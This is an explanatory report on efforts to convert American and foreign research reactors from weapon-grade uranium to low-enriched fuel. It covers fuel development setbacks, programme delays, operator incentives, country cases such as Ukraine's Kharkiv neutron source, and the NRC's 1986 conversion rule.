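After silicide fuel was developed, only a small share of research reactors still lacked a replacement fuel, but these reactors use most of the highly enriched uranium (HEU). The largest users in the United States are the Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) in Idaho, which has its own critical assembly, and the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) in Tennessee. Three smaller reactors also run on HEU: MITR at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MURR at the University of Missouri, and NBSR at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland. According to the National Academies committee, these sites together received about 210 kilograms of 93 percent enriched uranium a year in the decade before 2016. The United States also supplies HEU to BR2 in Belgium and to RHF, the high-flux reactor of the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble, France.

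Engineers have been working on a denser fuel for these reactors since the late 1990s. In 2026 they were still testing it.

### Why silicide was not dense enough

Engineers first estimated that most of these reactors could switch to LEU if the fuel meat held 6.5 to 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. Later calculations raised the minimum to about 9 grams for most of the American ones. Silicide fuel was approved at 4.8 grams. To reach 6.5 grams, silicide would have to fill 60 percent of the meat, a share above the manufacturers' limit. At 50 percent, the meat would hold only 5.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre.

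Wilson, Bergeron and colleagues, in *U.S. High Performance Research Reactor Conversion Program*, compare the MIT reactor's present fuel element with the planned LEU design. The uranium-235 in each element almost doubles, from 508 to 968 grams, while the total uranium increases ninefold, from 545 grams to 4.9 kilograms. The ninefold increase is close to the top of the National Academies committee's range of 5.6 to 9.4.

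Operators could have switched to silicide anyway and accepted a much lower flux, but the equal-performance rule was meant to spare them that.

### Uranium-molybdenum powder

Uranium metal contains more uranium per unit volume than any compound, but only one of its crystal forms, the gamma phase, is stable under irradiation. Adding molybdenum keeps the metal in that form. Too much molybdenum absorbs too many neutrons and makes the alloy harder to roll, so engineers settled on 7 to 10 percent by weight.

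They first tried the alloy as a powder dispersed in aluminium. This fuel can hold 8 to 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and manufacturers could make it much as they made silicide plates. That density is enough for BR2 and RHF, but too low for some American reactors and for Germany's FRM-II.

Early tests went well. Argonne irradiated miniature plates in ATR, and France's atomic energy commission irradiated full-size plates in its OSIRIS reactor. In the French test, IRIS-1, the plates thickened by only about 0.07 millimetres after 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions per cubic centimetre of fuel.

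In 2003, two more French tests of full-size plates failed, IRIS-2, also in OSIRIS, and FUTURE, in BR2. Both ran at higher power than IRIS-1, and their plates bulged sharply in places after about half as many fissions. This bulging, called "pillowing", can block the flow of cooling water.

The alloy had reacted with the aluminium around it. At high power, the reaction advanced until large voids opened in the fuel meat, which became too weak to hold the plate flat. Researchers then re-examined some of Argonne's miniature plates and found the same reaction at an early stage. Those plates had not pillowed because they were too small.

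IRIS-1 had succeeded partly because of its lower power and its powder. Its ground, jagged particles made the meat stronger than the smooth spheres used in later tests did. Only ground powder was available at the time, but the alloy is too ductile for factories to grind economically. The encouraging results therefore came either from plates that were too small or from a full-size test that used low power and ground powder.

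Developers either added silicon to the aluminium, which slows the reaction, or coated the particles with silicon or zirconium nitride to keep the two metals apart. Plates treated in these ways lasted to about 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions per cubic centimetre, or 60 percent burnup.

Above about 4.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, however, the plates again began to swell quickly. A single fuel for all the European reactors would have to last to 6.8 × 10<sup>21</sup>. This swelling must have a different cause, because it also occurred with coated particles that had hardly reacted with the aluminium. The leading explanation in 2016 was that the alloy recrystallises as damage builds up, which lets it swell faster. HERACLES, a consortium of European reactor operators, laboratories and the French fuel manufacturer CERCA, planned to heat-treat the powder to give it larger grains at the start.

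RHF is less demanding on its fuel, which undergoes at most 2.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions per cubic centimetre. The tests had already covered that level with a wide safety margin, but RHF could not convert until manufacturers had learned to coat powder on an industrial scale and regulators had approved the fuel.

### A solid foil

The American programme wanted one fuel for all its reactors, to spread the costs of development and a production line across them. Dispersion fuel was not dense enough for that. Developers therefore removed all the aluminium from the fuel meat and used a single foil of uranium with 10 percent molybdenum, called monolithic fuel. Wilson and colleagues give its density as 15.3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, more than three times that of approved silicide fuel.

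Many of the first miniature plates failed because the aluminium cladding separated from the foil. A zirconium layer about 0.025 millimetres thick on each side of the foil solved this. The National Academies committee was confident that the improved fuel could withstand 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> fissions per cubic centimetre, about as many as LEU fuel can undergo before its uranium-235 runs out.

The foil did better than the powder in the reactor, but it is harder to make. Workers cast an ingot of the alloy, cover it with zirconium and weld it into a steel can. They hot-roll the can, take out the foil, cold-roll it and cut it to size. Then they enclose it in aluminium, stack several of these assemblies in another steel can, and bond the layers under heat and pressure. As of 2016, nobody had shown that a factory could do this economically.

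Designers can prevent hot spots in dispersion fuel by putting less powder in some plates. A foil has a fixed density, so they have to vary its thickness instead. In the MIT design, the foil is about 0.33 millimetres thick in the outermost plates and 0.64 in most of the inner ones.

HFIR is much harder to supply with foil. It has 540 curved plates, and the fuel's thickness varies across the width of each. The plates of its inner element also contain boron, which absorbs neutrons while the fuel is new. In 2016 developers were still considering how to taper a foil for these plates and had few results.

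Reactors that convert to LEU lose neutron flux even with foil fuel. Wilson and colleagues estimate the loss at about 15 percent in the American reactors before any adjustments. To compensate, MIT plans to raise its reactor's power from 6 to 7 megawatts, and Missouri plans to go from 10 to 12. Higher power reduces the safety margin for cooling and can require new pumps and pipes. A reactor that mainly supplies neutron beams can improve its instruments instead, and one that irradiates samples can sometimes run for more days.

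BWXT, the company that makes fuel for the American reactors, estimated in 2014 how fabrication costs would change:

| Reactor | Estimated change in fabrication cost per element, compared with HEU |
|---|---|
| MITR | −5% |
| ATR | −1% |
| NBSR | +20% |
| MURR | +28% |
| HFIR | +81% |

These figures are probably too low. BWXT assumed that about 90 percent of foils and plates would pass inspection, as in HEU production. The committee considered this overly optimistic for a new and more complicated process. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the cast alloy, shipping, waste and changing the production lines.

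### How the dates slipped

In 2009 the programme expected to qualify the uranium-molybdenum powder fuel by 2010 and the foil by 2011. It planned to convert all 125 remaining reactors on its list by 2018. By 2015, according to the National Academies, it had moved qualification of the foil to 2022 and completion of the list to 2035. Part of the delay arose because the programme had added many reactors to the list, and the rest came mainly from failed tests and manufacturing problems.

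One irradiation experiment takes two to four years. Engineers design it, make the samples and irradiate them for six months to a year or more. The samples then need six to nine months to become less radioactive before technicians can examine them behind shielding. Peter Hanlon, who headed the NNSA office in charge, said in Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* (2016) that extra funding would not speed this up.

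The National Academies committee agreed that the tests took time, but it criticised how the programme had chosen its fuels. The programme had moved from silicide to alloy powder to foil, seeking a higher uranium density each time. Each change took it further from fuels that manufacturers knew how to make, yet it had not involved them during development. By the time it chose the foil, it was too far behind schedule to look for an alloy that was easier to manufacture. It had also given little thought to processing scrap and disposing of used fuel. The committee concluded that nobody had rigorously analysed the project as a whole.

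The committee also criticised the programme's outside review. The only team that examined the technical work had close ties to the programme, and it reviewed fuel development but not fabrication. The committee thought a good plan for managing technical risks could have shortened the delay.

Alan Kuperman, who coordinates the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas at Austin, told Physics Today more bluntly that the Department of Energy had spent years on fuels that nobody could manufacture. He blamed past mismanagement for part of the delay. His view is compatible with Hanlon's. Since money cannot shorten an irradiation test, testing the wrong fuel causes a delay that more funding cannot make up.

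The programme had begun to correct some of this before the committee reported. In 2009 it revised its schedule with advice from fuel developers and manufacturing specialists. From 2013 an independent group reviewed its overall management. The programme later added a systems analyst, a team to coordinate the different parts of the work, and a list of risks that managers checked every month. The committee welcomed these changes but called them unproven, and asked for independent experts to review every stage from fuel development to used fuel.

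Coordination seems to have improved. Wilson and colleagues describe a programme in four parts, each led by a different national laboratory: fuel qualification, fabrication, reactor conversion, and shared tasks such as transport. The MIT design, for example, leaves out the cooling fins partly because manufacturers probably could not make them on the new plates.

### The proposal to use 45 percent fuel in the meantime

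Under the 2015 schedule, the American reactors would need weapon-grade fuel for another 15 to 20 years. The committee proposed that they use silicide fuel in the meantime, enriched above the LEU limit but well below weapon grade. The higher enrichment would make up for silicide's density, which was too low for these reactors to run on LEU. INFCE had accepted 45 percent enrichment as a temporary level for similar reasons.

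The committee estimated the enrichment each reactor would need with silicide fuel at 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. It assumed the change would take five years, and calculated how much weapon-grade uranium the reactors would avoid using before their LEU fuel arrived.

| Reactor | Enrichment needed with silicide | Weapon-grade uranium per year | Total avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR | 35–40% | 120 kg | 1,080 kg |
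| HFIR | 35–40% | 80 kg | 960 kg |
| MURR | about 45% | 24 kg | 168 kg |
| NBSR | about 25% | 13 kg | 91 kg |
| MITR | about 35% | 8 kg | 56 kg |
| RHF | about 27% | 55 kg | 382 kg |
| BR2 | about 27% | 29 kg | 203 kg |

Including FRM-II, which would have needed fuel enriched to 50 to 60 percent, the total came to about 3.4 tonnes over 17 years. The committee also wanted the government to dilute the 20 tonnes of HEU it had set aside for civilian research reactors to the new level, which would have made the stock less dangerous even before the reactors used it.

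To estimate the benefit, the committee compared two ratios. A weapon made from 45 percent enriched uranium needs about 3.4 times as much material as one made from weapon-grade uranium, but a reactor also uses about twice as much of the less enriched fuel. Dividing the second number by the first gives the remaining risk:

2.0 ÷ 3.4 = 0.59

By this measure, fuel enriched to 45 percent reduces the risk by about 40 percent, fuel enriched to 27 percent by about 60 percent, and LEU by almost 70 percent. The interim fuel would therefore have provided more than half the benefit of full conversion, and for some reactors nearly all of it. The committee also expected a nearer deadline to help, because operators found it hard to take seriously a conversion date 12 to 17 years away.

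The committee conceded that fuel above 20 percent might look like a retreat from the goal of eliminating civilian HEU. Operators would face extra costs and licensing risks, and might have to convert twice. Kuperman thought they would resist the second conversion. He also worried that designers might build new reactors for 45 percent fuel, and that the US Navy, which had just begun to study LEU for its ships, would not accept a lower enrichment than research reactors used. The committee proposed to call the fuel temporary and continue developing LEU alongside it, but this would not require operators who were content with the temporary fuel to convert again.

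The five-year estimate also had a technical problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its approval of silicide on tests at a heat flux of up to about 140 watts per square centimetre, according to *A Plan to Qualify New Fuel for the High Flux Isotope Reactor* (Shokes, Miller and colleagues, 2023). Wilson and colleagues list peak values of 198 for MURR, 320 for HFIR and 476 for ATR. HFIR and ATR, which accounted for 60 percent of the projected savings, would therefore probably have needed new irradiation tests. High power did not rule out silicide, since FRM-II already used it with HEU. The proposal looks more realistic for NBSR and MITR, where the heat flux is lower but the savings are small.

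When Physics Today asked about the proposal in April 2016, the NNSA officials declined to comment, and Hanlon said the agency was still reviewing the committee's report. The American programme continued to work only on LEU fuels, and its reactors kept using weapon-grade uranium. If the five-year estimate had been right, they could have stopped around 2021. At about 210 kilograms a year, they would have used roughly a tonne less by 2026.

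### Where the reactors stand in 2026

The programme has since given up the idea of one fuel for every American reactor. HFIR's engineers began to study LEU silicide in 2017, and the project officially adopted it in 2019. The difficulty of making tapered foils probably influenced the choice, since silicide fuel, like HFIR's present fuel, is a powder in aluminium. Shokes and colleagues describe a plan to use 4.8 to 5.6 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. The National Academies committee had estimated that HFIR would need about 30 percent enrichment even at 5.8 grams, but it assumed an unchanged volume of fuel, so an LEU design presumably needs more fuel volume in the core.

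| Reactor | Planned LEU fuel | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ATR | Uranium-molybdenum foil | Still uses 93 percent fuel; also tests the new fuels |
| HFIR | Silicide, 4.8–5.6 g/cm³ | Needs tests at its own operating conditions |
| MITR, MURR, NBSR | Uranium-molybdenum foil | Regulator and NNSA still discussing qualification and conversion |
| BR2, RHF | Uranium-molybdenum powder or denser silicide | European consortium developing both fuels with the NNSA |

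The NNSA's undated overview of new fuels describes the foil as still in the final stage of demonstrations, after which the agency would submit its test results to regulators. According to the NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026), the two agencies were due to meet on 16 and 17 June 2026 to discuss how to qualify the fuel, the capacity to manufacture it, and the remaining steps for the MIT, Missouri and NIST reactors. The programme has evidently missed its 2022 target for qualifying the fuel.

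HFIR follows a different route because the Department of Energy's Office of Science, not the NRC, regulates it. Its engineers must test a demonstration element and then a complete trial core before they can ask for permission to convert.

In 2016, officials expected the American reactors to convert between 2026 and 2032, starting with Missouri and ending with HFIR, and BR2 and RHF to convert by 2035. The NNSA's overview lists the same reactors without dates. Because the foil was still unqualified in mid-2026, a first American conversion that year looks unachievable, and completing the last by 2032 looks doubtful.

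For BR2 and RHF, the NNSA and HERACLES are developing a denser silicide alongside the alloy powder. The committee estimated that silicide at 5.8 grams per cubic centimetre would need about 22 percent enrichment in either reactor. A slightly denser fuel, or slightly more room for it, could bring that within the LEU limit. Denser silicide also avoids the reaction between molybdenum alloy and aluminium that caused the failures of 2003, but it still has to pass its own tests.

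ATR's condition affects the other reactors because the NNSA tests its new fuels there. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) found that ATR averaged only 121 operating days a year between January 2015 and March 2025. The Navy, which regularly uses more than half of ATR's testing capacity, requires 200. Storage for ATR's used fuel could run out between 2028 and 2030, and the reactor would then have to stop operating. The Department of Energy has agreed to prepare a storage plan. A long closure would probably delay the replacement fuel as well as the Navy's work.

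The department intends to keep ATR running until at least the early 2050s and has suspended its plans for a replacement reactor. Without conversion, ATR could keep using weapon-grade fuel for another quarter century.

Costs remain uncertain. ATR and HFIR together account for more than 80 percent of BWXT's research reactor fuel business, and the committee had warned that fuel for the three smaller reactors would become much more expensive if those two did not share the production line. HFIR's switch to silicide removes about a third of that business from the foil line, so the 2014 cost estimates are probably even less reliable now.

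The converted reactors will also need a supply of 19.75 percent enriched uranium. The NNSA currently makes it by diluting surplus military HEU. In 2015 an official expected the material then in use to run out around 2025, or around 2033 if the Department of Energy also drew on HEU reserved for research reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) puts the date at 2040. The delays in conversion may have made the supply last longer, because a reactor needs more uranium-235 after conversion than before.

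After 2040 the reactors will need another source, and ATR alone may run until at least 2050. GAO expects a commercial market to provide the uranium, since research reactors and isotope producers need relatively little. If the American reactors replace 210 kilograms of HEU a year at the committee's ratio of 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms of LEU per kilogram of HEU, they will need about 1.2 to 2 tonnes of LEU a year. The Department of Energy estimated in 2024 that American power companies would want 50 tonnes of HALEU a year by 2035. The commercial market hardly exists yet. Only Russia and China can produce HALEU on a large scale, and the department expects reactor developers to request more than it can supply.

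## What operators and governments received in exchange

An operator who switched to LEU had to satisfy a regulator, shut down the reactor for some months, buy a new core and get rid of the old one. The United States offered help with much of this, but for many years it expected most foreign operators to buy the fuel themselves. Many operators who could have converted kept their HEU. Some governments were willing to convert but wanted things the usual offer did not include.

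### Studies, new fuel and the return of old fuel

Operators worried that their reactors would perform worse and that regulators would object. Argonne's engineers helped them calculate the performance and safety of an LEU core, at the conversion programme's expense. NNSA's *Research Reactor Conversion* lists feasibility studies, the safety analyses that regulators require, and help with obtaining LEU fuel as forms of support. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), an audit of the programme, officials planned to spend $26.3 million on studies of individual reactors between 2004 and 2012, about a third of the remaining budget. The programme had spent $139 million since 1978, mostly on fuel development.

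Those sums did not include the new cores, which were the main cost of a conversion. The Department of Energy bought fuel for American universities when it had the money, but foreign operators generally had to pay for their own. GAO's audit gives these figures:

| Reactor | Cost | Who had to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven US university reactors, 1984–2000 | $0.4–1.6 million each, mainly for making the fuel | Department of Energy |
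| Six more US university reactors, estimate of 2004 | $5–10 million each | Department of Energy |
| TRIGA reactor in Romania | $4 million for part of the fuel it needed | Department of Energy |
| SLOWPOKE reactor in Jamaica | $1.5 million for fuel | The operator |

The department made an exception for Romania because Romania was returning Russian HEU to Russia. US policy allowed the department to buy LEU in exchange for Russian-supplied HEU, but no such policy covered US-supplied HEU. Jamaica's HEU was American, so its operator had to find the money alone. This distinction made little sense as a defence against theft, since a thief would not care which country had supplied the uranium. Officials told GAO in 2004 that they were considering a change.

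The United States also took back used fuel, which many operators had no other way to dispose of. The Department of Energy set up a programme for American-supplied fuel in May 1996 and offered it to foreign operators of HEU reactors who agreed to convert. By October 2012 it had received 61 shipments from 31 countries, according to Messick and Galan (2012), in *The United States Foreign Research Reactor (FRR) Spent Nuclear Fuel (SNF) Acceptance*. Operators in high-income countries paid a fee for each kilogram of total mass, which the department raised in steps:

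| From | Fee per kg, LEU fuel | Fee per kg, HEU fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | up to $3,750 | up to $4,500 |
| January 2012 | $5,625 | up to $4,500 |
| January 2014 | $7,500 | $6,750 |
| January 2016 | $7,500 | $9,000 |

The fee for returning HEU fuel doubled between 2012 and 2016, so operators had a reason to send it early. But the department also introduced a minimum charge of $200,000 per shipment, which applied even to an operator with only a few kilograms. At the 2012 rate, $200,000 would have covered about 44 kilograms.

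Operators also needed liability insurance for the sea voyage, which could greatly increase the total cost. In some cases the department could reduce this expense by taking ownership of the fuel before it reached an American port.

The department had extended the programme to May 2019 at the request of many operators, who wanted more time for LEU fuels to be ready and to plan what to do with their used fuel. Some then postponed shipments simply to put off the expense. Messick and Galan warned that if too many waited until the end, the department might have to limit its help to those with the greatest need.

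### The audit of 2004

GAO found that 39 of the 105 reactors on the programme's list had converted or were converting by July 2004. No suitable LEU fuel existed yet for 31 others. The remaining 35 could have converted with fuels that were available or soon would be, but only four planned to.

| Reactors able to convert | Number | With plans to convert | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 8 | 0 | No federal money |
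| Abroad, with American HEU | 20 | 3 | Enough HEU in stock, cost of new fuel |
| Abroad, with Russian HEU | 7 | 1 | Fuel not yet on sale, further analysis, enough HEU in stock |

Six of the eight American reactors were at universities. Their operators said they would convert if the government paid, and GAO found no other significant obstacle. But the office that supported university reactors had a small budget, and the White House budget office had not approved its requests for more money. The Department of Energy said it had not made these reactors a priority because they used less than a kilogram of HEU a year.

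The Energy Department's cost estimate probably made conversion look less attractive. It put the cost of converting one campus reactor at $5–10 million, about as much as the $8.5 million the entire conversion programme received in 2004. An engineer at the department's Idaho laboratory had earlier estimated $2–4 million. The State Department noted that earlier university conversions had cost at most $1.6 million, and accused the office of exaggerating costs to avoid pressure to spend money. Energy officials replied that four of the reactors needed fuel that only a French factory still made, but they could not document either estimate.

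The universities were in no hurry to convert. They did not think thieves would want their fuel, and one operator said that even experienced staff needed almost two days to reach it inside its concrete enclosure. An official at the Department of Energy saw a different reason to convert, which was that it would help the United States persuade other countries to do the same.

Another university converted its reactor in 2000 but still had its old HEU in 2004 because the department had not collected it. The operator was eager to get rid of it. The department's university office received extra money to remove such fuel only after a group of reactor operators persuaded Congress to add $2.5 million to its budget. Until then, the university still had to guard the HEU.

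Abroad, many operators had enough HEU to last for years. Some reactors in France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had cores designed to last as long as the reactor. To convert, their operators would have had to discard usable fuel they had already paid for and buy LEU to replace it. Jamaica's operator expected LEU to improve the reactor's performance but could not afford it, and had enough HEU for perhaps another 20 years.

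Take-back and promises of further HEU meant little to these operators because they rarely bought fuel or sent any away. Those incentives worked much better on the operator of HFR, a reactor at Petten in the Netherlands that used 38 kilograms of HEU a year and regularly produced used fuel. The operator agreed to convert so that it could return its used fuel and keep receiving American HEU until the reactor was converted.

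Of the reactors with Russian-supplied HEU, only one, in Kyiv, had a date for conversion. Its HEU was running out, and the operator had to order new fuel by the end of 2004. The operator expected performance to fall by a tolerable amount and running costs to stay about the same, and it wanted to remove the risk of theft. But Argonne officials warned that it might order more HEU if the Ukrainian regulator did not approve LEU in time. Converting is cheapest when an operator has to buy fuel anyway, so one that has just received HEU may take years to answer an offer to convert.

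### What changed after the audit

GAO recommended that the department consider giving the university reactors a higher priority. It also asked officials to weigh the costs and benefits of more incentives for foreign operators, especially those who wanted to convert but lacked the money. The department agreed. In its reply, the NNSA promised to speed up the university conversions and to approach reluctant operators with a new plan that would include unspecified incentives.

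The American conversions soon went ahead. *U.S. Domestic Reactor Conversion Programs* (Meyer and Woolstenhulme, 2007) describes seven projects that Idaho National Laboratory managed for the NNSA. Texas A&M University and the University of Florida converted their reactors in September 2006, after shipping their old cores away. The laboratory scheduled the other four universities and NRAD, the Department of Energy's radiography reactor, for 2007 to 2009. These were seven of the eight American reactors on GAO's list. All seven could have used existing fuels in 2004, so the conversions seem to have depended on money and priority.

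The eighth was a small test reactor that General Electric owned in California. It was still running on HEU in 2016, although the conversion programme had money and political support by then. According to the National Academies, a legal dispute between the company and the Department of Energy prevented the programme for years from paying the operators even to discuss conversion.

The National Academies committee reported that the Nuclear Security Summits, meetings of national leaders that began in 2010, had also produced incentives for foreign operators at individual sites, including facility improvements and payment for fuel. It recommended that negotiators keep a "toolbox" of incentives and be flexible, because countries had different concerns. Some wanted control over their fuel supply, some valued the prestige of an HEU reactor, and some worried about how a deal with the United States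 would look.

Closing a reactor could be better than converting it. In 2004 an Israeli reactor was due to close, and operators in Japan and Portugal had yet to choose between closure and conversion. The committee suggested that efforts in Russia might focus on closing reactors that scientists rarely used, such as critical assemblies, since better computer codes had made some of them unnecessary.

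An operator closing a reactor has no use for feasibility studies or new fuel. Removing the old fuel would help, and a payment to the institute or its staff might too. But a government that paid for closures could spend much of its money on reactors that were going to close anyway. The number of civilian HEU reactors in Russia had fallen to 32 by 2016, almost entirely through closures.

### Chile, Mexico and Libya

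The National Academies committee described several conversions that were technically straightforward but needed more than money. It chose them as encouraging examples, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts failed.

Chile's government would convert its reactor only if Chileans made the silicide fuel themselves. Its foreign partners helped build a fuel plant, train the staff and qualify the plant's fuel. The work took ten years, but it addressed the government's concern about depending on foreign suppliers and gave Chile the skill to make reactor fuel.

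Mexico wanted to convert its TRIGA reactor and return the used fuel, but not under a bilateral agreement with the United States. The IAEA therefore arranged the agreements, inspected fuel in France and Mexico, and acted as the intermediary when fuel moved between Mexico and the United States. Mexico, Canada and the United States announced the completed conversion at the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit. The operator had also been short of money in 2004, so the legal framework was probably not the only thing that had delayed the conversion.

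Libya's government had decided to convert but was worried about safety, because no research reactor had yet run on the Russian LEU fuel it was to receive. An international expert and a Libyan colleague examined quality control at the Russian factory. At the reactor, a foreign team helped install an underwater inspection system and an endoscope to examine the fuel's surface. It also helped set up equipment for "sipping" tests, which sample the water beside a fuel element to detect leaking radioactive material. The team then trained local staff to use the equipment, so that the Libyans could check the fuel themselves instead of relying on the manufacturer's assurances.

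### The small Chinese-built reactors

China built Miniature Neutron Source Reactors at home and in Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Each produces about 30 kilowatts and has a core with about one kilogram of uranium enriched to more than 90 percent. Universities and laboratories use them for teaching and for analysing samples. Neither China nor the other five countries had previously taken part in efforts to reduce HEU use.

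Reactors this small rarely need new fuel, so the American programme had to offer a complete replacement core. In 2005 the programme started a joint project through the IAEA, and every country with one of these reactors took part. The project found that the reactors could run on uranium enriched to about 12.5 percent. It also produced a general safety report that each operator could adapt for its own regulator instead of repeating the analysis.

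The China Institute of Atomic Energy helped prepare the LEU cores. With American cooperation, it built a test facility near Beijing where engineers could assemble each core, measure it at almost no power and adjust it before sending it abroad, so the small laboratories receiving the cores didn't have to do this work themselves. A working group that the IAEA set up in 2011 coordinated the conversions and the return of the HEU to China.

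The National Academies reported in 2016 that the first of these conversions was under way, more than ten years after the project began. That was a lot of preparation for one kilogram of HEU per reactor, but the same preparation served several reactors, and each needed to exchange its core only once. The project also brought China into the effort, which buying fuel from another supplier might not have done.

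### Kyoto's critical assembly

Kyoto University uses its critical assembly, which has three cores, for experiments and for training students from around the world. In 2004 GAO listed the assembly among the reactors that could convert with existing fuel. One core could, and it switched to silicide fuel in 2024. The other two needed a new fuel, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), and did not convert until 2025. Argonne's 2004 judgement that 35 reactors were ready to convert was therefore too optimistic in at least this case.

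American and Japanese engineers chose a uranium-molybdenum alloy for these cores. South Korea's atomic research institute donated its equipment and skills to turn the alloy into powder. The French manufacturer CERCA mixed and pressed the powder, designed an aluminium cladding for it, and made hundreds of pieces. The alloy's reaction with aluminium had ruined plates in powerful reactors, but it was presumably not a problem at the very low power of a critical assembly.

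The university's new fuel replaces its old cores and allows a wider range of experiments. The NNSA calls the assembly the world's most flexible for testing HALEU fuels. Developers of new power reactors need such tests, so the university can offer them a service that few others can. However, the NNSA was describing its own project, and experiments had not yet started when it published that description. The conversion also left the university's scientists without the assembly for at least four years. It stopped operating in 2021, and in December 2025 the university was still waiting for the Japanese regulator's permission to resume.

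### Ukraine's neutron source

The Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology, in eastern Ukraine, had dozens of kilograms of HEU left over from the Cold War. In 1994 Matthew Bunn, then a White House adviser and now a proliferation researcher at Harvard, tried to persuade the US government to buy it but failed, according to Physics Today's *Prominent Ukrainian physics institute imperiled by Russian attacks* (2022). In 2010 the United States offered a new research facility for the HEU instead of money.

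In April 2010 Presidents Obama and Yanukovych agreed that Ukraine would give up its HEU by the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit. In exchange, the United States would supply LEU fuel and build a neutron source in Kharkiv that would be fully operational by 2014, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2012). Scientists would use it for research and to produce more than 50 medical and industrial isotopes. Russia took the HEU to dilute it, and the United Kingdom helped pay for the removal.

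The neutron source is not an ordinary reactor. An accelerator fires electrons at a target of tungsten or uranium, which releases neutrons into a core of LEU. *Neutron Source Facility of the National Science Center* gives the core's multiplication factor as less than 0.98, which means that each generation of neutrons is less than 98 percent as large as the one before. The chain reaction therefore dies out when the accelerator stops. While it runs, the core multiplies the neutrons from the target by up to about fifty:

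1 ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 50

Ukraine and the United States had planned to sign a detailed agreement in July 2011 but signed it in September, partly because Ukraine wanted assurances that the Americans would finish building the research facility, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Ukraine Sign Deal to Remove Uranium* (2011). The newspaper put the cost of the facility at $25 million. In a statement carried by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the US government expected its total assistance to exceed $60 million. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine unveils new nuclear research facility* later put the American contribution at more than $70 million. That is about $300,000 for each of the 234 kilograms of HEU that left Ukraine under the deal.

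The last HEU shipments left Ukraine by March 2012, and by then the United States had delivered replacement LEU to Kyiv and Kharkiv. The agreement between the two governments let Ukraine keep a small amount of HEU for basic research and for building the neutron source, although both governments said that all of it was gone (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Small amount of HEU remained in Ukraine*, 2012). The panel, a group of independent experts, estimated the amount at tens or a few hundred grams, far too little for a weapon. The exception probably made the deal easier for the institute's scientists to accept.

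The neutron source took much longer than promised. The White House's *Joint Statement by the United States and Ukraine* (2014) announced that construction had finished in March of that year, but equipment still had to be installed and tested. World Nuclear News then reported a planned start in March 2015. Staff loaded the fuel in October 2021, seven years after the facility should have been running. They were still preparing for operation and seeking licences when Russia invaded in February 2022.

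The staff put the facility into long-term shutdown at the start of the invasion. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian strikes hit Kharkiv's Neutron Source* described it as still shut down in September 2025. Russian weapons hit the institute's grounds 74 times in the first five months of the invasion, according to *Russian strike knocks out power at Kharkiv nuclear subcritical facility, IAEA reports* (Stezhensky, 2026). Another strike cut off the facility's power for about a day in March 2026.

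Its scientists have continued to prepare for future operation. The Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology's *Study of the physical processes in nuclear sub-critical facilities* (2026) covers trial operation and further licensing. *Nuclear safety validation for the design fuel loading of the subcritical assembly* (Karnaukhov, Zelinsky and colleagues, June 2026) presents new safety calculations for the core.

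Ukraine gave up its HEU within two years of the agreement, but its scientists then waited more than nine years to load the neutron source, which has never operated regularly. The war accounts for the shutdown since 2022, but not for the earlier delay. Ukraine's negotiators had good reason to ask for assurances in 2011. Keeping some of the uranium until the facility was running would have given them a firmer guarantee, but it would also have left weapon material in Kharkiv for another decade.

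## Export conditions and licensing rules behind the offer

Most operators of research reactors have to buy fuel repeatedly, and they had few suppliers of HEU. According to the National Academies' *Progress in Eliminating HEU Use*, almost all HEU research reactors ran on American or Russian uranium, and China supplied a small number. American shipments also need an export licence, so US officials could set conditions whenever an operator needed more fuel. They could do this with reactors that needed regular supplies, such as Petten's HFR in the Netherlands, but not with reactors whose first core lasts for their whole life.

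The United States tightened its export conditions gradually. In the late 1970s the Carter administration said it would avoid new commitments to export large amounts of HEU except for projects of exceptional merit. It also required the president's own approval for any supply above 15 kilograms. American HEU exports fell from a peak of more than 2,500 kilograms in 1967 to nearly 700 in 1978 and about 160 in 1990.

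### The 1986 rule for American reactors

The NRC licenses the research reactors of American universities and companies, and it wanted them to set an example for operators abroad. In July 1984 it proposed to make them convert, and received more than 150 letters in response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1986) sets out the final rule, known as 10 CFR 50.64, and the reasons for it. The rule took effect on 27 March 1986 and has four main provisions:

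- The NRC will not permit construction of a new HEU reactor unless the applicant shows that it has a "unique purpose".
- The operator of an existing reactor may not start to acquire more HEU fuel once acceptable LEU fuel is available for that reactor.
- The operator must also replace all the HEU fuel it already has, on a schedule that the NRC sets.
- A reactor that does not have to use LEU must use fuel enriched as close to 20 percent as is available and acceptable.

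A unique purpose is work that nobody could reasonably do without HEU. It might be a long-term experiment in the national interest, research that needs a neutron flux only HEU can provide, or a specially designed core. Operators of existing reactors had until 29 September 1986 to claim a unique purpose.

Operators had to convert only if federal funding was available. Every year, each operator had to send the NRC a proposal that either certified that funding was available or stated that it was not. An operator that certified funding also had to propose a schedule, and the NRC would then review the safety analysis and issue an order to convert. An operator without funding only had to report that again 12 months later.

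The commission thought the government should pay because conversion served national policy, and because the law required it to regulate research reactors as lightly as possible. It estimated the measurable cost for all affected operators at $12–16 million. Besides new fuel, its list of costs the government might cover included the remaining value of a company's HEU, revenue lost during the shutdown, more frequent refuelling, transport, safety analyses, and guarding the old fuel until someone collected it.

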